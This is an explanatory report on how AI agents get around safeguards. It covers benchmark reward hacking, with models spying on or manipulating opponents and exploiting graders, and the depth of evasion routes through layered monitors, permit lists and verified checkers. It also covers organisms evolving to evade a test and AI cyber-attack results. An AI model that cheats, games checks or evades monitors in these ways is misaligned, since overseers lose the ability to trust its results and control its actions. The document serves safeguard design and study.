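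In the two-player games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, agents could cheat using either of two plans of nearly equal length. One file revealed the opponent's private instructions, and another in the same folder held text that the game inserted into what the opponent saw on each turn. An agent that had found the folder could spy on its opponent by reading the first file or manipulate it by changing the second, which took only about one extra command. On average, the 12 models spied in 17.5% of runs and manipulated in 3.8%. GLM-5.1 spied in 60% and manipulated in 5.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did each in about a third. The extra command does little to explain why the gap is so wide in one model and almost absent in another. Some models may regard manipulation as worse than spying, or may not have realised what the second file was for.

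Across all 21 games and four kinds of cheat, the models cheated in 17.2% of runs on average, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They exploited bugs in a game's code in 34.8% of runs but read hidden answers in only 12.7%, even though exploiting a bug usually means reading the code, understanding the mistake and working out how to use it. This may be partly because the code was in plain view and the answers were not. A weak player can also trigger some of the bugs by accident.

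Instructions also affected how often models cheated. In one experiment, all five models cheated less when told to follow the rules and even less when explicitly forbidden to hack, though some cheating remained. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under that kind of pressure.

Most of the models in these experiments are now out of date, and rates have since both risen and fallen a lot. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts the tasks on which a model cheated in at least one attempt. In one comparison of 104 tasks, the share rose from 1.9% for GPT-5.1 to 68.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it rose from 1.3% for GPT-5.5 to 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The upward trend ended with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the share fell most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair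 tasks.

The honest work on these tasks did not get longer and then shorter. GPT-6 Astra is also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably didn't stop finding the exploits. The fall is more likely due to a change in willingness, perhaps because developers had begun to train against cheating. The rise is harder to interpret because the researchers did not give every model the same access to the Internet and to each software project's history, where an agent can sometimes find the official solution.

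A lower cheating rate on a fixed set of tasks may also hide a shift to harder tasks. Gabor and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models cheated less on their test problems but also solved more of them, and couldn't rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder ones. The relative-length hypothesis predicts such a shift, since a task that was long and difficult for an older model may be quick for a newer one. To test this, researchers would have to make tasks harder as models improve and compare models on tasks that are equally difficult for each.

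An agent that is willing to hack can do so only if the task has something to exploit. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) studied agents on several research tasks and found that the opportunities to hack varied greatly from task to task. On a task built around BFCL, a test of whether models can call software functions correctly, the paper's checks flagged most runs as hacking. On a task built around AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, no agent hacked in any run. Even Claude Fable 5, which used the widest range of tricks of any model in the study, found none on that task that it was willing to use.

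## How does the design of a safeguard change the number and length of ways around it?

Depth depends only on the shortest route around a safeguard, so closing a longer route doesn't change the depth. Suppose three sequences disconnect the sensor on the ten-button panel, one of four presses and two of six, and each begins with a different button. If designers remove both six-press sequences, the depth stays at four and the number of circumvention plans falls by only 2%. If they remove the four-press sequence instead, the depth rises to six and the number of plans falls by 98%.

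Designers often put safeguards in series, so that an agent has to get past all of them. Three layers that each take three steps to defeat take nine steps together, unless something defeats several at once. For example, a sandbox, a monitor and an approval system might all read their rules from the same settings file. If an agent can reach and change that file in four steps, the shortest way around all three takes four steps, and adding another layer that reads the same file would not make it longer.

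The nine-step route may even be easier to find than the four-step one. If the planner can tell when it has got past each layer, that feedback works like the lamps on the panel, which cut the search for nine presses to 3,000 trials. Finding a four-press route through a shared fault, with no sign of progress along the way, could take 10,000. So extra layers add much more protection if the planner can't tell which of them it has defeated.

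Shared weaknesses also make it wrong to estimate how often all the layers fail by multiplying their failure rates. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that if two components each fail at most once in *n* cases, both fail at most once in *n*² cases, but only if the failures are independent. Suppose three monitors each miss 1% of circumvention plans. If they fail independently, one plan in a million gets past all three. If a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about one in a thousand does. Three monitors built on the same language model could easily have such a blind spot.

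### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a way to do this arithmetic for a whole system. The attacker's goal goes at the top of a tree, and the ways to achieve it branch out below. In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe, and an attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Each of these may have its own branches. For instance, to learn the combination by eavesdropping, an attacker has to listen to the owner and also get the owner to say it.

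The tree has two kinds of branching point. At an OR point the attacker needs only one branch, so the cost is that of the cheapest branch. At an AND point the attacker needs every branch, so the costs add up. If each basic action is counted as one step instead of a sum of money, the total at the top of the tree is the depth. The three layers above form an AND point that takes nine steps. The shared settings file is a separate branch that takes four. The attacker can use either, so the depth is four.

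In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the safe's combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack is to threaten the person instead, which costs $60,000. Any spending that raises the bribe above $60,000 is therefore wasted.

He makes a similar point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about whether its keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but an attacker could record the victim's typing far more easily than break a key of either length. He compares lengthening the key to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

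The method's weakness is that a tree contains only the attacks somebody has thought of. Schneier recommends passing the tree to other people, over several months if necessary, and admits there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack. A forgotten attack can only make the true cost of the cheapest attack lower than the calculated one, because adding an option can't raise the minimum. An attack tree therefore gives designers an upper limit on depth, although they want a lower limit.

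### Counting unknown flaws

Adding up the branches at an AND point also overstates the attacker's work when the same flaw opens two layers. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed a measure that avoids this, called *k-zero-day safety*. It scores a computer network by the smallest number of distinct unknown flaws that an attacker would need to reach something valuable. If *q* stands for a sequence of attacks that reaches it, the score is

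$$k=\min_{q}\ \bigl(\text{number of distinct unknown flaws used in } q\bigr)$$

Nobody can say which services have unknown flaws, so the method assumes that every service reachable over the network might have one.

*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013), a later version of the work, gives a small example. An attacker on the Internet wants control of an inner computer that accepts remote logins. A firewall blocks direct connections to it from outside, but an outer computer that runs a website can connect to the inner one. Both computers use the same software to accept remote logins.

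Suppose first that anybody may try to log in to the outer computer. The attacker could break into the website or get through the firewall, and then use a flaw in the login software to reach the inner computer. Either route takes two flaws. But the attacker could also use the login flaw twice, once on each computer. That takes two steps but only one flaw, so *k* is 1.

Now suppose the outer computer accepts logins only from a list of approved addresses. The attacker needs another flaw to get around the list, so every route takes two flaws and *k* is 2. A scanner that looks for known flaws would rate the two arrangements as equally secure.

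The score leaves out the number of routes. Suppose each of the four possible flaws, in the website, the login software, the firewall and the address list, has an independent 5% chance of being available to the attacker. With open logins, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time. With the address list, the attacker needs the login flaw and at least one of the other three, so the rate falls to about 0.7%. With only one two-flaw route, it would be 0.25%. Wang and colleagues did not rely on such probabilities because they consider the discovery of flaws too chaotic to predict.

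Their case studies show that sensible-looking precautions may not increase *k*. In one network, three web servers run the same software, and any of them gives access to the target. Replacing the software on two of them makes no difference, because an attacker needs to compromise only one server. In another network, an administrator adds a backup server. Depending on where the backup is placed, the number of unknown flaws an attacker needs stays at two, rises to three or falls to one. It falls when an attacker can reach the backup through known flaws and the backup is allowed to connect to the original.

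Computing *k* exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network. Checking whether an attacker needs at least a small number of flaws, such as three, is much easier. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues add in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the original method assumes a complete map of possible attacks, which is hard to produce. The results also depend on the map's assumptions about people. If every computer might have a malicious insider, every network scores zero, and the measure can't help choose between them.

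The measure treats all unknown flaws as equally likely and covers only attacks over a network. It also counts unknown flaws, not steps, so a plan with forty steps that uses only stolen passwords has a *k* of zero. For an AI agent, *k* is at best one component of depth. Even a fairly high *k* doesn't guarantee safety, since the builders of Stuxnet had four unknown flaws to use.

### Forbidding some actions or permitting only some

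The list of approved addresses in that example is a *permit list*, which blocks everything except its entries, whereas a *forbid list* blocks only its entries. The two can leave very different numbers of routes open, because a permit list blocks the routes its designers didn't know about and a forbid list leaves them open.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 commands, and 50 of them would each defeat a safeguard in a single step. The designers have identified 40 of these. If they forbid those 40, ten one-step routes remain. If they instead permit only the 30 harmless-looking commands that the job needs, a one-step route remains only if at least one of the ten unidentified commands is among the 30. If the ten are scattered at random among the 960 commands that look harmless, the permit list has about a 73% chance of containing none of them.

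The gap grows for longer plans because a permit list reduces the number of commands available at each step. There are about 800 trillion possible five-step plans with 960 commands, but about 24 million with 30. A permit list also blocks new commands by default, whereas a forbid list allows them until somebody adds them to the list. Yudkowsky's drug example is about a forbid list, where the AI keeps moving to the nearest plan that nobody has blocked.

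Permit lists have drawbacks too. If the honest plan needs a command that isn't on the list of 30, the agent has to take a longer route or give up. Agents in the experiments by Thaman and by Zhong and colleagues cheated more when the honest work was longer, and some cheated when the task could not be done honestly, so a list that is too strict could make an agent more likely to look for a way around it. A short list can also permit far more than it seems to. If one of its 30 entries is a general-purpose programming language, the agent can do almost anything that the language can.

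A permit list can also replace a judgement that nobody knows how to make. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, discusses machines that manufacture DNA. Nobody can reliably predict whether an arbitrary sequence would be dangerous, so he suggests that a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences and that a gatekeeper refuse all others. The gatekeeper then needs no knowledge of biology, only a tamper-proof way to compare sequences. This would work well for a laboratory that repeatedly orders the same sequences, but much less well for one that designs new ones.

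### What isolation removes from real tasks

*BenchShield* applies the same idea to graded tasks for AI agents. It argues that designers should set a boundary by declaring which files the agent may hand over and letting nothing else from the agent reach the checker, rather than follow the usual practice of forbidding each exploit after an agent uses it.

To find out what such boundaries would prevent, the researchers used their 456 runs, which three annotators had judged independently. Of these, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking. This is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the sample mixes exploits that agents used unprompted with exploits that people had told them to look for, and it includes only runs with complete records. The paper describes its source as more than 31,000 public runs. Nearly all of those come from two benchmarks, which supplied only 73 of the 456 runs.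 The other 383 came from checks that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3 run on their own tasks.

The 314 runs contain 419 separate episodes of reward hacking. The paper sorts the weaknesses that agents used into seven classes.

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can see tests or answers that should be hidden |
| Authority | The agent can change something that belongs to the checker |
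| Handoff | Something other than the agreed submission reaches the checker |
| Reward source | The score comes from a place the agent controls |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed result counts as a pass |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback or leftovers from earlier runs give something away |
| Adequacy | The check accepts work that misses the point of the task |

In 110 episodes, the agent entered through one weakness and got its score through a different one. The weaknesses in these chains tend to come in the same order. Observation weaknesses came first in 69 of the episodes and last in only four, while reward-source and failure-handling weaknesses came first in five and last in 77. In the most common chain, with 24 cases, the agent first controlled something that belonged to the checker and then got its score from an untrustworthy source.

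An agent needs every link in a chain, so removing any one of them breaks it. Fixing reward sources and failure handling would have broken 77 of the 110 chains (70%), although the agents might then have found other ways to finish. These fixes would have helped much less with the other 309 episodes, most of which apparently needed only one kind of weakness.

The agents started exploring early, but the median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Inspecting the environment before the agent starts would therefore miss the exploit itself, although it could reveal the weakness that makes the exploit possible. Checking the final answer may also miss the exploit, because a copied answer can look the same as an honest one.

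The researchers then considered six common ways of isolating an agent from its checker. For each, they worked out which recorded routes it would have blocked if it had been the only protection.

| Protection | Share of exposed tasks it would have fixed |
|---|---|
| Run the checker in a separate environment | 82–95% in each of the first four classes |
| Hide the checker's files until it runs | Most of what a separate environment fixes in the observation class |
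| Run the agent without administrator privileges | About half in the observation and authority classes |
| Make the task's files read-only | A third in the authority class |
| Restrict low-level system functions | 2% |
| Block outgoing network connections | 2% |

A separate environment is clearly the best of the six. The figure for blocking the network is low mostly because nearly all the exploits in the sample were local. It would probably be higher for tasks whose answers are online.

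None of the six addressed failure handling or adequacy. Those weaknesses depend on how the checker interprets what it receives, so keeping the agent away from the checker doesn't help. For example, a program that records a pass whenever the tests crash will do so however well its environment is protected.

In two runs from Terminal-Bench 3, agents cheated and got full marks even though the checker was isolated. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. It handed in a proof containing a setting that turned off part of the check. In the other, the agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public copy of the task, converted them to the right format and submitted them. Another agent did the same task honestly and got the same score. Both cheating agents handed over only the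 required file, so a list of permitted files would not have stopped them. A safeguard would have had to restrict what the file could contain or where its contents could come from.

The researchers did not rerun the agents with the protections in place, so their percentages measure how many known routes would have closed, not how much less the agents would have cheated. An agent that finds one route closed may look for another, although the agents that Thaman ran on hardened tasks rarely used one.

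The same paper presents a tool for auditing tasks. The tool recovered between 77% and 100% of the exploit chains that the annotators had found, depending on the benchmark, using only the task's files. BenchJack recovered 23% to 94%. The tool can also monitor a run using records from the surrounding system. It reached a verdict on 87.5% of 144 test runs, and 96% of those verdicts were right. A language model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. Many of the facts that matter, such as which files the checker really read, never appear in the transcript.

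*BenchShield* also includes a simplified mathematical model of the grading process, which a program can check exhaustively. In the model, a separate environment closes every observation, handoff and reward-source route, but some routes of those kinds in the recorded runs would have stayed open. For instance, the model classes a mailbox as public if the agent is meant to read it, so it can't represent such a mailbox that happens to contain the answer.

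### What a proof can rule out

Formal verification proves mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a program behaves as specified for every possible input. Testing finds only some circumvention plans, whereas a proof that holds rules out all of them within its model, including those nobody has thought of. The density of circumvention plans in the model is then exactly zero, so an agent can't find one there however long or cleverly it searches.

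The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach). Its developers have proved that the code does what its specification requires. The proofs also rule out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, so an agent confined by seL4 can't escape through one of those errors in the verified code.

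Any remaining routes have to go through something the proofs assume. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions. About 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors, a similar amount on others, and about 1,200 lines that start the system have to be correct. The hardware has to work as the model describes. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved, because they could overwrite the kernel. The proof that programs can't leak secrets to one another covers only the channels in the model. The developers know that it leaves out timing, so a program might learn something from how long an operation takes.

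Sison (2026) describes efforts to include timing in the proofs. Hardware is part of the difficulty. In earlier tests of one x86 and two Arm platforms, none could clear all of the processor's internal state between programs, so some timing channels were impossible to close.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, discuss two real attacks that exploited behaviour missing from formal models. Rowhammer changes the contents of a memory cell without writing to it, although formal models usually assume that only a write can change a cell. Spectre exploits the way processors run instructions before determining whether they are needed, which leaves traces that another program can detect. Existing proofs are still correct, but the attacks show that they describe a machine slightly different from the real one.

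Murray and van Oorschot think the main benefit of a proof is that it concentrates doubt on the assumptions. They quote one of seL4's developers, who wrote that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation". An auditor can then focus on the few parts that remain. A proof also restricts how people may use a system, because it stops applying once somebody connects a device that breaks an assumption.

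*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes a compression library that Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, wrote with Anthropic's Claude Code in about two months. The library comes with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns exactly the original. Testers then ran it 105 million times on unusual inputs and found no memory flaws in the library, but they did find a way to crash it through a part that nobody had verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that they also found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

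Relying on a proof also assumes that the proof checker is correct. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the checker accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug that made Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot, while Anthropic's genuine proof is 13 million lines long.

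Such bugs hardly matter to a mathematician trying to write a correct proof, who would almost never trigger one by accident. They matter much more when an AI agent searches for anything the checker will accept. The checker then acts as a safeguard, and a bug in it may offer a shorter route than a real proof. A second, independently written checker should help, because a false proof would have to get past both. In the terms used for networks, this raises *k* from 1 to 2. But Lean's developers warn that someone could still write a single proof that exploits unrelated bugs in each checker.

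### "Guaranteed safe" AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach from software to what AI systems do in the world. In their proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a limit on the probability of a violation. The AI's outputs take effect only if they pass.

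They argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its restrictions within a day of its release. Testing is also less reliable when a system recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers formally verified that its landing software was free of certain internal errors. But by one estimate, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission. He doubts that anyone will soon model a human body, let alone a society, well enough to prove that an AI's actions won't harm it.

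Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort directly on working out what could go wrong and why.

Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that a world model can be inexact if it is a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true and the equipment is safe at any temperature below 50, the equipment is safe. Such a model may contain circumvention plans that would fail in reality, but it leaves out none that would work. As a result, the verifier rejects some harmless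 plans. If the model allows for too much, the verifier rejects nearly all of them, and the system is safe but useless.

Critics and defenders mostly disagree about whether anyone can build a model that is both sound and useful. In the comments on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea "risible" outside narrow, well-understood settings and asks for a working demonstration. Another commenter asks what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. This is hard to answer for any safeguard that includes a human reviewer, because a model that allows for everything a person might be persuaded to do would rule out almost nothing.

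The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, funds a programme based on these ideas called Safeguarded AI. The programme has since moved towards problems that are easier to model. In an interview published in November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had abandoned the selection process for one part of the programme. It widened another part from controlling physical systems to building general tools for mathematical assurance, including software and hardware verification. By May 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was concentrating on cybersecurity and on finding out which security-critical systems people can verify today. ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in AI, not to the critics.

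Software suits this method better than biology does, because a program already consists of symbols and its designers decide what it may do. But a verified component increases the depth only if the shortest route ran through the component it replaces. Suppose an agent can leave its sandbox in four steps through a flaw in the kernel, or in six by getting an operator to approve a misleading request. Replacing the kernel with a verified one raises the depth from four to six. To raise it further, the designers would have to change how the operator approves requests.

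## How do an agent's tools and skill change what counts as deep?

A plan's depth is the number of steps in it, and what counts as one step depends on the agent. A fluent typist enters a familiar password as a single action, while a beginner hunts for each letter, although both press the same keys. An agent that can carry out several actions as a unit has fewer decisions to get right, so a plan that is deep for one agent may be shallow for another in the same environment.

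A blind search may need a billion trials to find the nine-press circumvention sequence on the ten-button panel. Suppose the planner learns 20 skills, each a fixed series of three presses, and three of these skills in the right order produce the nine-press sequence. The planner now has 30 options at each step, the ten buttons and the 20 skills, and needs only three correct choices. Trying every sequence of three choices takes 30³, or 27,000, trials, even though the panel hasn't changed and the sensor still needs nine presses.

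In general, if each skill bundles *m* steps and the menu grows from *b* items to *B*, the number of trials for a route of *d* steps goes from *b*<sup>*d*</sup> to

$$B^{\,d/m}$$

This reduces the search only if *B* is smaller than *b*<sup>*m*</sup>, which is 1,000 on the panel. There are 1,000 possible three-press skills, so a planner that had all of them would gain nothing over one that had none. Skills help only when the menu is short and happens to contain the right ones.

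| Skills on the menu | Correct choices needed | Trials, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the ten buttons | 9 | 1 billion |
| 20, none of them needed | 9 | 20 trillion |
| 20, including one of the three needed | 7 | 22 billion |
| 20, including two of the three needed | 5 | 24 million |
| 20, including all three needed | 3 | 27,000 |

A planner with 20 skills, only one of which is among the three it needs, is 22 times worse off than a planner with no skills, because the other 19 add options that don't help. Twenty skills picked at random from the 1,000 would include all three with a probability of about 1 in 146,000. But agents learn skills from practice, and honest work can teach them the ones that a circumvention plan needs. An agent that has repaired a hundred web servers can find a settings file, change it and restart a service without much thought, and on a badly designed system those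 three skills may be enough to turn off a monitor.

### Skills as options

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe such skills, which *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) calls *options*. An option has three parts: the situations in which the agent can start it, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each situation. In the paper's example, an agent can start the option of opening a door only where there is a door. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open.

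A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a planner can choose actions and longer skills from the same set. The planner can also join two options into a new one. Single actions joined this way form a fixed macro, like the three-press skills on the panel.

Most options are more flexible than that, because the policy responds to what happens. If designers harden an environment by renaming a settings file, a macro that opens the old name stops working, but an option for finding the settings file still works and is still one choice. Thaman tried varying file names, among other changes, and this presumably works best against agents that follow a memorised recipe. Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can do better than it planned by interrupting an option when a better one becomes available. Such an agent can abandon an honest routine as soon as it notices a shortcut.

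It is hard to predict which skills would make a given plan short. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) proves, under a standard assumption about computation, that no fast algorithm can reliably find a set of options (skills) close in size to the smallest one that lets planning finish within a given number of rounds. This is a worst-case result, and agents evidently pick up useful skills without solving the problem. But it suggests that designers can't simply calculate which new skill would make a circumvention plan short enough to find.

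### Affordances and skill

An agent's *affordances* are the actions, tools, permissions, memory and time available to it. Its skill includes what it knows about the world and how well it recognises partial progress. Affordances determine which plans the agent could carry out, and skill determines how likely it is to come up with each one.

| Change | Does it add new plans? | Does it make existing plans cheaper to find? |
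|---|---|---|
| New tool, permission or network connection | Yes | Only if it also reveals something useful |
| More time | Yes, plans that were too long to finish | Yes, it allows more attempts |
| Memory between sessions | Yes, plans that need earlier information | Yes, the agent need not search again |
| Parallel copies | Only plans that need several things done at once | Yes, in proportion to the number of copies |
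| Knowledge of the world | No | Yes |
| Recognising partial progress | No | Yes |

An eleventh button that disconnects the sensor directly would be a new tool, cutting the depth from nine to one for every agent, whatever its skill. The three-press skills don't let the planner do anything it couldn't already do. Parallel copies mostly help with search. A thousand copies can split a billion trials into a million each, which reduces each copy's search as much as making the plan three presses shorter. A single copy guided by the progress lamps needs only 3,000 trials. Copies do make new plans possible when a task requires simultaneous actions in different places, such as turning two keys at opposite ends of a room.

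With enough copies and time, a search can get around a safeguard without skill. A contributor to an online discussion of deception in AI gives an example from 2000. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually, organisms evolved that recognised the test environment, stopped replicating there, and started again once released. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, organisms evolved that sped up at random, so some of them got through. Both workarounds arose without planning, from a great many organisms being tried. The contributor doesn't consider this strong evidence about realistic AI systems, because the conditions are so different.

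An agent can also use progress that someone else left behind. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that built on a different model's progress on a target system, which saved it time and money. On the panel, if one agent has made the first six of the nine presses and nobody resets the machine, the next agent needs at most 1,000 trials. Cleaning up fully after an incident therefore restores some of the original depth.

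An agent can also use skill to get new affordances, by writing a tool it lacks or finding a password. Strictly, the plan to write and use the tool was already in the plan space, and skill only made it easier to find. But an engineer who looks only at the tools an agent starts with may badly underestimate what it can do. Removing an affordance is still a more durable protection than setting a time limit. If a plan needs a network connection and there really is none, no amount of skill will make it work, whereas a two-hour limit protects less as agents get faster.

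### How many levers the environment offers

Contributors to the same online discussion disagree about whether simple environments can teach researchers much about complicated ones. One argues that an AI will deceive people if it has a goal, deception would be a good way to achieve it, and nothing in the AI prevents it from finding and carrying out that strategy. On this view, the important uncertainties are mostly about the AI, so researchers can study them in environments simple enough to understand.

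The contributor who told the story about Ofria agrees that this is true in the limit, but thinks that in practice deception is a quantitative matter that depends on how powerful the system is, how strongly the environment rewards deception, and how many "complex levers" the system can easily pull. There may be a threshold above which an AI easily finds actions such as using an existing service that achieves its goal, without working out how the service does so.

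Such a service is a ready-made option. A telephone beside the panel, connected to a repair firm, would let the planner have the sensor removed with one call, even if the firm's engineers needed fifty steps to do it. But a rich environment also has more services to search through. If there are 10,000 services and a plan needs two particular ones in order, a blind search may take 100 million trials, while a planner that understands what the services are for might need only a few. Adding services therefore helps a skilled agent far more than a blind one. This makes a threshold plausible, although the contributor hasn't measured where it might be.

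The threshold matters to people who hope to get useful safety research out of AI systems they don't fully trust. The contributor points out that part of their optimism depends on the systems being useful before they are "wildly competent". The contributor thinks it plausible that systems become useful below the threshold, but isn't very confident.

Each side seems right about a different question. An experiment in a simple environment can provide decent evidence of whether an agent is inclined to get around safeguards, but it can't show how many choices the agent would need to do so on a company network with thousands of services. That depends on both the network and the agent's skill.

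### How fast skill is growing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises a model's skill as a *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

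A model can sometimes complete a plan much longer than its time horizon. Suppose a model completes a 27-hour task half the time and is equally likely to fail in each hour of work. It will complete a 270-hour task about once in 1,000 attempts, so 1,000 attempts give it a better than even chance of at least one success. The plan's length is therefore little protection if nobody notices the failures, but it protects quite well if the first failure raises an alarm. At the present pace, a new model a year later would complete the 270-hour task on its first attempt half the time.

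Models improve more slowly at work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many steps in a circumvention plan, such as opening a file, are easy to check. But predicting whether a human overseer will become suspicious is closer to the kind of judgement that models lack.

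The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how many steps AI models complete in a simulated attack on a small company network. The attack, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, or more than half an hour per step, so these steps are already large bundles of commands. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

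The models also completed more steps when the institute let them process more text, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, raising the success rate from 30% to 60% would only require raising the chance of getting past each step from 96.3% to 98.4%. A modest improvement in reliability at each step can therefore take a long plan from almost impossible to routine.

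Real steps vary in difficulty, and some models get stuck at particular ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the same network up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute points out that one can't tell from such a record whether a model lacks the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

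In February 2026, the institute estimated from its shorter cyber tasks that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute calculated these figures with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, because without it the newest models succeed too often to calculate this length.

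AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, is a better test of whether careful design keeps a network deep. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose security design had been reviewed and which had no intentionally planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two later models solved it in every completed run, without human help.

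Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took a little over five hours. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

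All three models faced the same network, so the difference between them comes from skill. However, the conditions favoured the attackers. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra starting access, which may have shortened the route. The results still show that a network can have a route its designers neither planted nor noticed, and that one model can easily manage a route that another cannot.

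The improvement on real software is similar but less complete. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real systems with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, so some routes were still too hard for both. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was about the same on easy, medium and hard challenges, which suggests that these labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for that model.

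### The same skill in honest work and defence

Skill shortens honest plans too, and whether it makes circumvention more likely depends on which plans it shortens more. On the panel, where the honest route takes eight presses and circumvention takes nine, a random planner disconnected the sensor in 9% of its successes. Suppose the 30-item menu includes the three circumvention skills and two honest skills that replace six of the eight honest presses. The honest route then takes four choices and circumvention takes three, so a random planner disconnects the sensor in about 97% of its successes. If the 30 items include the two honest skills but none of the circumvention skills, circumvention takes nine choices, and only about one success in 24 million disconnects the sensor.

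Practice at honest work should favour the second kind of menu, although general skills such as editing files help with both routes. A shortcut also offers much less of an advantage when an agent is more reliable. At 93% reliability per step, the figure that fitted Thaman's agents, eleven extra honest steps cut a planner's chance of finishing by more than half. At 99%, they cut it by about a tenth.

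Defenders can use the same models to find routes and remove them. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's staff spent two weeks attacking a test copy of their own research platform. A model that started with an ordinary researcher's access found a five-step route to other users' data. Finding it cost less than £150 in model usage. The institute's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since closed it.

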